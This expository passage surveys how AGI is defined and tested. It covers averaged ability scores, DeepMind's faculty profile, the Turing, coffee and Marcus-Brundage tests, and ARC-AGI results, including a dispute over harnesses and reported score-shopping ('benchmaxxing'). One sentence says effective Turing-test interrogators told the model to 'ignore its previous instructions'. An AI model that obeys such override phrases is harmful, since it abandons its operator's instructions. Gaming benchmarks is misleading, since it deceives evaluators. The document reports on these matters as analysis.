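The total rose by 30 points in about two years, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't change. Both models scored zero for storage, which means that, unlike most adults, they couldn't retain new information from recent experience, such as the plot of a story or a user's standing instructions.

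Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI". Their score leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and they don't intend it to predict which jobs AI will automate. A system could therefore score 100% and still be unable to do a tax lawyer's work.

### The dispute over averaging

Adding up ten scores lets a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory isn't general, however good it is at mathematics. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole.

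The overall score depends heavily on the choice of average. Written as proportions, GPT-5's ten scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their arithmetic mean is 0.57. Their geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is zero because one of the scores is zero. GPT-4's geometric mean is also zero, so this measure shows no progress between the two models.

Fourati thinks that the arithmetic mean is too generous and that the strictest alternatives are too harsh. He therefore uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, 0 gives the geometric mean, and lower values punish weak scores even more. Averaging the results over all exponents from −1 to 1 gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. (His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the published total.)

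He is right that a single average can hide a severe gap, but his figures depend heavily on his choices. Because a score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, he replaces it with a floor of one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a mean of 16%. With the published scores, a floor of one thousandth would give about 31%, and a floor of one trillionth about 4%. None of these floors comes from a measurement of GPT-5's memory.

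The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 1%, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 39%, while its arithmetic mean would barely change. One lucky answer on a memory test could cause this. Fourati's combined measure is less sensitive, but a system with nine perfect scores and one zero would still score below 40% on it, compared with 90% on the arithmetic mean.

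Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect percentages on unrelated scales to agree. GPT-5's results also count against the idea that one missing ability holds back all the others, since it got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing despite having no long-term storage. People's abilities may depend on one another in ways that a machine's do not.

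As with the invented systems A and B, the right average depends on the intended use. An AI system can proofread without long-term storage, but it needs that storage to learn a job over several months. Buyers would learn more from the ten separate scores than from either average.

### A profile instead of a score

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework of March 2026, by Burnell and colleagues including Legg and Morris, divides cognition into ten faculties and reports results for each separately, with no total score. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties.

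The procedure has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a wide range of held-out tasks for each faculty, in several formats, so that success doesn't depend on one familiar type of question. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

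Burnell and colleagues say that a system scoring above the human median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately but not of whole people, because someone with a below-average memory may be excellent at reasoning. Few people are above the median on everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be. If scores followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the figure would be one in 11. A test of AGI that used this threshold would therefore set "human-level" well above the typical person, and most people would fail it.

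A profile doesn't completely avoid the averaging problem either. Memory, for example, includes remembering facts, events, skills and things to do later. Evaluators have to combine these into one memory score, which could hide a severe weakness in one of them. Burnell and colleagues suggest that statistical models may do better than simple averages, and want evaluators to report the uncertainty of each estimate.

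The larger obstacle was a shortage of tests. The researchers who proposed the framework saw large gaps at the time in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good existing benchmarks were public, so models could have been trained on them. The researchers illustrated the method with three hypothetical systems and said they were working with academics on held-out tests. They also acknowledged that researchers still needed to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

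### Does every definition depend on a choice of tasks?

All five definitions require someone to choose what counts. Legg and Hutter's definition needs a reference computer, Chollet's needs a range of tasks, and the *Levels of AGI* framework needs a list of items to determine whether a system succeeds at "most" of them. The two frameworks based on psychology each need a list of abilities, and their lists differ. Hendrycks and colleagues have three categories for memory, while Burnell and colleagues have one. If Hendrycks and colleagues merged their three into one and weighted the resulting eight categories equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 65% without any change in its answers.

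Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this dependence is unavoidable. He defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, transfer and robustness, and states all of them relative to a set of tasks, a task distribution (how often each task comes up), a measure of performance and a budget of resources. In his basic proof, a system can do one task but not another. It can qualify as AGI if only the first task ever comes up, but not if only the second does. He concludes that a claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, unless it specifies a task distribution.

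The proof is sound, but Majumdar draws stronger conclusions than his mathematics supports. He claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, but his proof uses a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the system fails on 2%, tasks it can't do would have to replace about 3% of the mix before it lost its status. A tiny change is enough only when the system is already very close to the limit.

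He also claims that no definition based on a performance threshold can hold for every task distribution. Yet he proves that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest possible average score over all distributions equals its score on its worst task. A system that clears the threshold on every task therefore clears it under every weighting. This standard is very demanding, but it is well defined and doesn't require agreement on weights.

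Measuring general intelligence with a list of tasks requires agreement on the list, because a critic can always add a task that the system fails. Including every possible task doesn't solve this problem. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. Whenever two agents behave differently, someone can construct an environment that rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's. Ranking agents across all environments therefore requires weighting the environments, and the choice of weights can change the ranking.

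In his last main result, Majumdar uses Rice's theorem, a standard result about the limits of computation, to argue that no program can correctly decide for every possible agent whether it is AGI by examining its code. Evaluators could still test a particular system. If the list of tasks is finite and each task has a time limit, they can run the system on all of them. If the list is very large, they can draw tasks at random and report a margin of error.

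The argument shows that anyone claiming AGI needs to state a set of tasks, but it doesn't show that such claims are meaningless. A car's fuel economy also depends on where and how someone drives it, so regulators publish a standard driving test. Majumdar's objection that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" applies only to forecasts that don't specify the tasks and how to score them.

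For a definition to give a fair test, its tasks and pass mark must also be fixed before anyone sees the system's results. Leike and Hutter's do-nothing agent gets a nearly perfect score because someone chose the weights after seeing how it behaves. A company can do the same on a smaller scale by selecting tasks after seeing its own system's results.

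## Which tests of human-level intelligence have been proposed, and which have been passed?

Another way to check for general intelligence is to name a task that seems to require it and see whether a machine can do it. Researchers have proposed such tests since 1950. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists more than a dozen tests and frameworks, and notes that researchers don't generally accept any of them as a test for AGI. Language models have passed the Turing test, the oldest and most famous of them, at least in short conversations. Most of the others are unpassed or disputed.

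### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing based his test on a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a woman and with a man pretending to be a woman, and tries to work out which is which. Turing proposed replacing the man with a machine and asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figures often treated as the pass mark, five minutes of conversation and a 70% success rate for interrogators, come from Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

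Turing argued that if nobody can tell a human and a machine apart from their answers, nobody has grounds to call the human intelligent and the machine not. A program can do better on such a test if judges have a reason to excuse its poor answers. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Judges expect gaps in the knowledge of a child writing in a second language, and the chatbot reportedly convinced 33% of the judges at one event that it was human.

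The best evidence on current systems comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogators and the people being questioned. Each interrogator messaged a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which one was human. If interrogators can't tell the difference, they should pick the AI system as the human about half the time.

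Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% when the models were told to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With a minimal prompt to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa won 38%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, which shows that interrogators could spot a weak program.

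The five-minute games allowed a median of only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran a second experiment with 15-minute games. They used GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games, while ELIZA won 17%.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the test in Finnish, expecting the model to fail because it had been trained on much less Finnish than English. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions so that the result wouldn't depend on a researcher's skill at prompting. In 36 games, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model passed in the sense that the researchers found no significant difference between the judges' performance and guessing, but small studies often miss real differences. Among the judges who decided, the data are compatible with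 a true rate of correct identification from about 35% to 68%.

Judges in both the American and Finnish studies relied heavily on writing style to decide who was human. In the American study, style was the reason interrogators gave most often for their verdicts. Only 12% of them asked about knowledge or reasoning, the kind of question Turing had in mind, while most made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. Style misled the Finnish judges, who took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human and did worse than chance when they judged by language.

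Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system seems. They deny that tricks alone explain the result, because a winning model has to seem more human than the real person it competes with. But they concede that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. The persona greatly raised GPT-4.5's win rate but presumably didn't change what it knew or how well it could reason, which is good evidence that the test measures something other than intelligence.

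### Originality, coffee, study and work

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test in 2001 as a better alternative to Turing's. They named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. A system passes if it repeatably produces something, such as a story, that its designers cannot explain from its design.

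Passing was supposed to show creativity, but an opaque system might pass without being creative. Engineers can describe how they trained a language model, but they can't trace in detail why it wrote a particular sentence, whether dull or brilliant. There is no agreed verdict on whether language models pass, because none do if a general account of training counts as an explanation, while nearly all do if the explanation must be detailed.

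The coffee test, which Scientific American describes as "often attributed" to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, recognise an unfamiliar coffee maker, and look for the coffee and a mug. Success would show that it can combine perception, movement and everyday knowledge. A robot trained on one machine in one kitchen could make coffee there without this broader ability. In January 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot operating a pod coffee machine after learning from videos, and in 2025 University of Edinburgh researchers described a robotic arm that made coffee from spoken instructions and adjusted to changes around it. Both are progress, but neither robot had to find its way around a stranger's home.

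Ben Goertzel's robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take the same classes as the students and earn a degree. Passing would show that it can learn many subjects over several years. Language models already pass many university exams, but their training data may have included the textbooks and similar exam papers, so these passes are weak evidence of an ability to learn. No AI system appears to have earned a degree this way. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, which suggests why doing so would be hard.

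Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005. A machine passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. As with OpenAI's Charter definition, engineers could raise that share by building a separate machine for each job, without ever producing a general system. Nilsson favoured systems that people could teach to do thousands of different jobs, and the test is much more informative about generality when one system has to do them all. No system has passed. Tests built from paid work show that AI can do some professional tasks, but a job also includes the work that connects those tasks.

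### Tests with several parts

Combining several tests makes it harder to pass with one trick. The forecasting site Metaculus does this to decide when its questions about AGI have an answer. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
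- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

A typical Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." People know that "it" means the trophy, and would mean the suitcase if the last word were "small". The inventors chose such sentences so that statistics about which words occur together wouldn't be enough to identify what "it" refers to. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, statistical methods did far better than anticipated, at least on the existing set of puzzles.

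Requiring a single system was meant to rule out four specialized systems bundled together. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them* objects that someone could further train a model such as GPT-5 on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and the Atari game. One network would then do everything on the list, but it might be no better at anything else.

Observers also disagree about how many of the four criteria AI systems have met. According to a second-hand report by Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted only the Atari game as unmet in February 2026. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the conversation test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, in which judges can look for weaknesses and change their questions. Mollick seems generous in counting this test as passed.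 The interrogators in the American study were laypeople, and the most successful ones typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, so judges who knew these methods would be harder to fool.

The Metaculus question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* has stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that can include images and audio, assemble a detailed model car from its instructions, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. Current models are strong at the last two, but no known system has met all four criteria.

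In 2023, researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and elsewhere released GAIA, a benchmark of 466 questions meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Answering one may involve searching several websites, reading a file and combining the results. People scored 92%, while GPT-4 with software tools scored 15%. Later systems have closed most of this gap. A high score is evidence that a system is a competent assistant, but some of the answers are public, so contamination may inflate scores.

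### The ten Marcus-Brundage tasks

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. As Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, explain, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Both men agreed that this would be strong evidence of generality. They describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do:

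| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
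| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Different systems may do different tasks, and developers may tailor them to some extent. The main loophole is that ten weeks of specialist work on each task could produce successes that are little evidence of any one system's generality. The rules exclude ten completely separate systems and let the judges comment on how general the successful ones are.

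No task officially counts as met, because the judges haven't ruled, and there is no independent tally of all ten. The public evidence is strongest for three tasks:

- **Proofs.** In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI used its GPT-6 Astra model to convert the proof into checkable form and verify it. That is an impressive example, but the bet's suggested standard is success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.
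- **Discovery.** The proof itself came from a more capable internal model. It was still under independent scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote, and the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a scientific discovery and how much people contributed.
- **Video games.** Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Those games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

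Current models can attempt the other seven tasks, but they must also meet the required standard. A model that usually writes accurate obituaries fails if it sometimes invents a fact, and people disagree about which books deserve a Pulitzer. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In an early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that figure is weak evidence of opinion after the releases of 2026.

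Even a clearly worded milestone can be hard to score. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecaster first thought events had clearly refuted the prediction, but found the case more ambiguous after checking.

### Passing without the ability, and failing with it

The table compares the tests by the shortcut that each leaves open.

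| Test | What the system must do | Shortcut | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Seem as human as a person in text | A persona and a casual style | Several models pass with lay judges in 5 to 15 minutes |
| Lovelace | Produce something its designers can't explain | Opaque inner workings | No agreed verdict |
| Coffee | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Practice in one kitchen | Partial demonstrations |
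| Robot student | Earn a degree alongside students | Course material in the training data | Exam passes, no known degree |
| Employment | Do the jobs people do | A separate machine for each job | Not passed |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Meet four criteria with one system | Extra training on each criterion | Disputed |
| Metaculus, stricter version | Meet four harder criteria | Extra training on each criterion | No known pass |
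| Marcus-Brundage | Do eight of ten tasks | Tailoring systems to tasks | No ruling before the end of 2027 |
| GAIA | Answer practical research questions | Published answers | Most of the gap to people has closed |

The people who designed these tests chose tasks that they saw no way to do without general intelligence, but engineers or the training process then found a way. This is likely to keep happening, because developers work towards a test once it becomes famous.

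Tests can also fail by rejecting systems or people who have the ability being tested. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human in 73% of games, so most of the people it faced failed the test. A machine may also have to hide what it can do, because not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human. In the coffee test, a robot could plan every step correctly but drop the mug because its gripper is clumsy. A person who can't use their hands would also fail, but that wouldn't mean they lack general intelligence. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, out of their bet partly because they didn't want it to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

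*How to test for artificial general intelligence* describes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the judge can design any experience for the system and doesn't reveal it in advance, so developers couldn't prepare for particular tasks. The result would depend on the judge's choices, so a fair verdict would need many judges and tasks.

### Are critics moving the goalposts?

When a machine passes a test, people often stop regarding the task as a sign of intelligence, a pattern now called the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as an "odd paradox". A saying associated with the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". If critics can always replace a passed test with a harder one, no evidence could convince them.

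When a machine passes a test of intelligence, a common response is that the test may have measured something else. This objection is reasonable if there is evidence for it other than the pass itself. People once expected a machine that could beat the world chess champion to be capable of much else, and Deep Blue wasn't. For the Turing test, the evidence is the effect of the persona and the questions that interrogators asked.

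Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticized Marcus in September 2026 for the standard he applied to Astra. He had helped to develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which is based on a well-educated adult, but he responded to claims about Astra by citing the ten tasks, several of which Forrester said look more like superintelligence. The criticism is partly fair, because a system that matched ordinary adults and experts on all six of the easier tasks would still need to complete two that almost no human could manage to meet the terms of the bet. But Marcus didn't invent the tasks in response to Astra, since he and Brundage had published them 20 months earlier.

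Marcus has also raised his own threshold. In 2022, he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet in which a system had to meet three of five benchmarks to count as AGI (Marcus, 2022). The benchmarks included understanding films and novels, writing bug-free code, and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They did not yet include prize-winning books, screenplays or discoveries.

Conversely, Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses others of weakening the term "AGI" by redefining it as broad performance and neglecting reliability and learning. He is right about the tradition that began with Goertzel's book, but Gubrud's older definition was about taking over human work, so neither side's standard is the only original one.

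## What do the ARC-AGI scores show?

Engineers can usually prepare a system for a famous test, so François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, to make preparation help as little as possible. Because he sees intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, each puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are unpublished. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. AI systems took about five years to do well on the first version, released in 2019. On the third, released in March 2026, the best score rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months.

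### Grid puzzles and games without instructions

Each task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids and then a single unpaired grid. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the unpaired grid. For example, one pair might begin with a closed green outline on a black background and end with the inside of the outline coloured yellow. Another pair might have a closed outline and a broken one, with only the closed one ending up yellow inside. The rule is to fill closed outlines with yellow, which the solver must then apply to five new shapes in the unpaired grid. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version, reports that people take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task.

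ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but each task combines several rules. For example, a row of small symbols along the top of the grid might be a legend that gives each symbol a colour. The solver would have to recognise the legend, find larger copies of the symbols further down, and colour each copy to match. ARC-AGI-2 tasks take people about five minutes each.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games that come without instructions, so players have to discover even the aim. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the controls can include up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. A game might open with a blue square, some grey walls and a small pattern in one corner. Pressing a key moves the square, and bumping into a red tile rotates the pattern. By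 trial and error, the player finds that the level ends when the square enters a doorway marked with the same pattern. The next level adds a tile that changes the pattern's colour, so the player has to combine a new discovery with the old one.

All three versions assume only what psychologists call core knowledge. This includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, that a shape has an inside and an outside, and that some objects pursue goals. The games exclude letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". The aim is for people and AI systems to start with the same knowledge, but this is only partly possible with a language model, which has read far more about puzzles and video games than any human player.

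### What the human score of 100% means

ARC Prize (2026) launched the third version with the slogan "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human score means that each game can be finished by some people, not that a typical person would score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game in San Francisco, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it on first sight. Six or more people solved many of the games. ARC Prize (2025) had made a similar claim for the second version, in which each task had been solved by at least two people.

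ARC Prize scores AI systems on the games by comparing the number of actions they take on each level with a human baseline. To set the baseline, it ranks the people who completed the level from fewest actions to most and uses the person at or just below the middle, such as the third of five. People who gave up don't count, so the baseline represents a typical successful player. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but this scoring method should produce an average well below 100%.

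### How actions become a score

For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the baseline by the number of actions the AI system took and squares the result. Squaring penalises trial and error heavily. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1% on that level. Later levels count for more, because the first level is an easy introduction that a player can sometimes pass by luck. In the public game ls20, random moves win the first level about once in 355 attempts.

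Here is an invented example for a game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Baseline actions | AI system's actions | Level score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0.0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **31.7** |

The system completes four of the five levels but scores only 32%. A system that finished every game but took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a system can't solve the games. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for a slow level in the same game but not for an unfinished one.

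Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points, so the score measures how much exploration a system needs but not how much computing it uses.

### Results on the grid puzzles

In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on the first version of the test within a $10,000 limit on computing costs. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o had scored 5% in 2024. o3 could reason at length before answering, which made it much better at unfamiliar puzzles. OpenAI had also trained it on the public training puzzles, which gave it practice with the format.

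The second version was much harder for AI. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported a score of 3.0% for o3. By December, ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a task, and 54% for a system by the company Poetiq, at $30 a task. Poetiq's system made Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of official scores, lists July scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 and 90.4% for Claude Opus 5.

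ARC Prize itself doubts that these gains came only from better reasoning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a developer could practise for the test without seeing any secret puzzles. A model generates new puzzles of the same type and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few secret ones would be very different from anything the model had practised on. ARC Prize believes this happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it.

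Its evidence includes a case in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being given it. ARC Prize sends puzzles to models as grids of digits, and the prompt contained no reference to ARC-AGI or to which digit stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's code. This strongly suggests that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from practice. The 2025 competition shows how well practice can work. A team from Nvidia won with 24% on the second version of ARC-AGI, eight times o3's score, using a small model of 4 billion parameters that it trained on artificial puzzles and trained further during the test.

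### Why did the games defeat earlier models?

For the third version, ARC Prize published only 25 of the 135 games. It made the unpublished games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics, so that practising on the public ones would help less. It tests commercial models on 55 of the unpublished games. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%.

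ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies three common failures. Models noticed what an action did but didn't work out the general rule, mistook the game for another one they knew, or won a level without learning how the game worked. These look like failures of learning, but the test conditions may have contributed to them.

An experiment in *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text games, supports this explanation. *DiG-bench* converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text, keeping the logic as similar as possible, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. The original games also require spatial reasoning, some of which the text versions couldn't reproduce, and the public games are easier than the secret ones. Still, a model that could barely score on the official test could work out much of the underlying logic when the games were presented as short strings of text.

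OpenAI identified another problem in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 7.8%. After every move, ARC Prize's harness kept the model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning between moves and summarising long conversations (a method called compaction) instead of cutting them. Sol's score on these games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

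Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16% on the secret games a few days earlier. This was the best official score until September, when Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 35% and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

### Astra's two scores

On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for Astra on the same 55 unpublished games. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

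| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, because the model finished games in fewer moves. But memory mattered more than reasoning effort. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than its best result in the standard harness.

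A score of 62.7% could come from finishing every game with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or from failing some games outright. The second is probably closer to the truth. Both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort setting in 167 cases. If ARC Prize ran all 55 games at six settings, there were 330 cases, and the adapter, judging by its scores, solved nearly all of them. The standard harness would then have solved only about half.

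ARC Prize favors a minimal harness because, it argues, people can build their own intelligence into the software. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. With a harness built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a more extreme example, a harness into which ARC Prize put as much human knowledge as it could. It scored 95.3% on the public games in April, when the best official score was 0.50%. Giving every model the same simple interface excludes such help and makes models easier to compare.

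OpenAI argues that the adapter matches how people use the models. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, both retain reasoning and use compaction, and neither feature contains anything about ARC's games. Chollet accepted much of this argument. In his response to OpenAI's results, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to all customers. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

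The standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with Sol, because ARC Prize tested both that way. Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Constantin notes that many reports, including her own outlet's, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's adapter score of 99.9%. The adapter score is fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remembered their own thinking from one move to the next. The standard harness isn't entirely neutral between models, though, because it disadvantages those trained to rely on their earlier reasoning.

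Most of Astra's lead must come from the model, because Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games with much the same memory features. Constantin's headline is therefore wrong to credit the harness instead of the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that OpenAI's adapter is proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. Rivals can't run it on their own models, but they can offer similar memory features, and ARC Prize has published its testing code.

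### Fewer moves than people, at a higher price

Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, and Live Science reports that it used 51.7% fewer per level on average. The 96% must refer to the adapter runs, because a system that beat the median person that often would score far above 62.7%. Astra did no better than the median person on the other 4% of levels, but it still scored 99.9% overall because the bonus for fast levels can offset slow ones.

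Astra learns these games from less experience than people do, but it is far more expensive. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 a game. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to roughly $18 to $21 per solved game. ARC Prize also calculates that the electricity to run a human brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

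OpenAI's published figures changed around the launch. Live Science, citing Fortune, reports that a draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the final announcement gave 99.9%. Both figures appear in ARC Prize's table, the lower for maximum effort and the higher for high effort. OpenAI therefore seems to have switched to the best of several runs, and the 1.3-point difference could easily be chance. Constantin counts five metrics that OpenAI revised after launch. One was Astra's rate of invented facts, which OpenAI changed from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, attributed the changing figures to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests with small changes until the score peaks. Their complaint about how OpenAI reports results is fair, but benchmaxxing can't explain a rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in tests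 that ARC Prize ran itself.

### New learning or practice?

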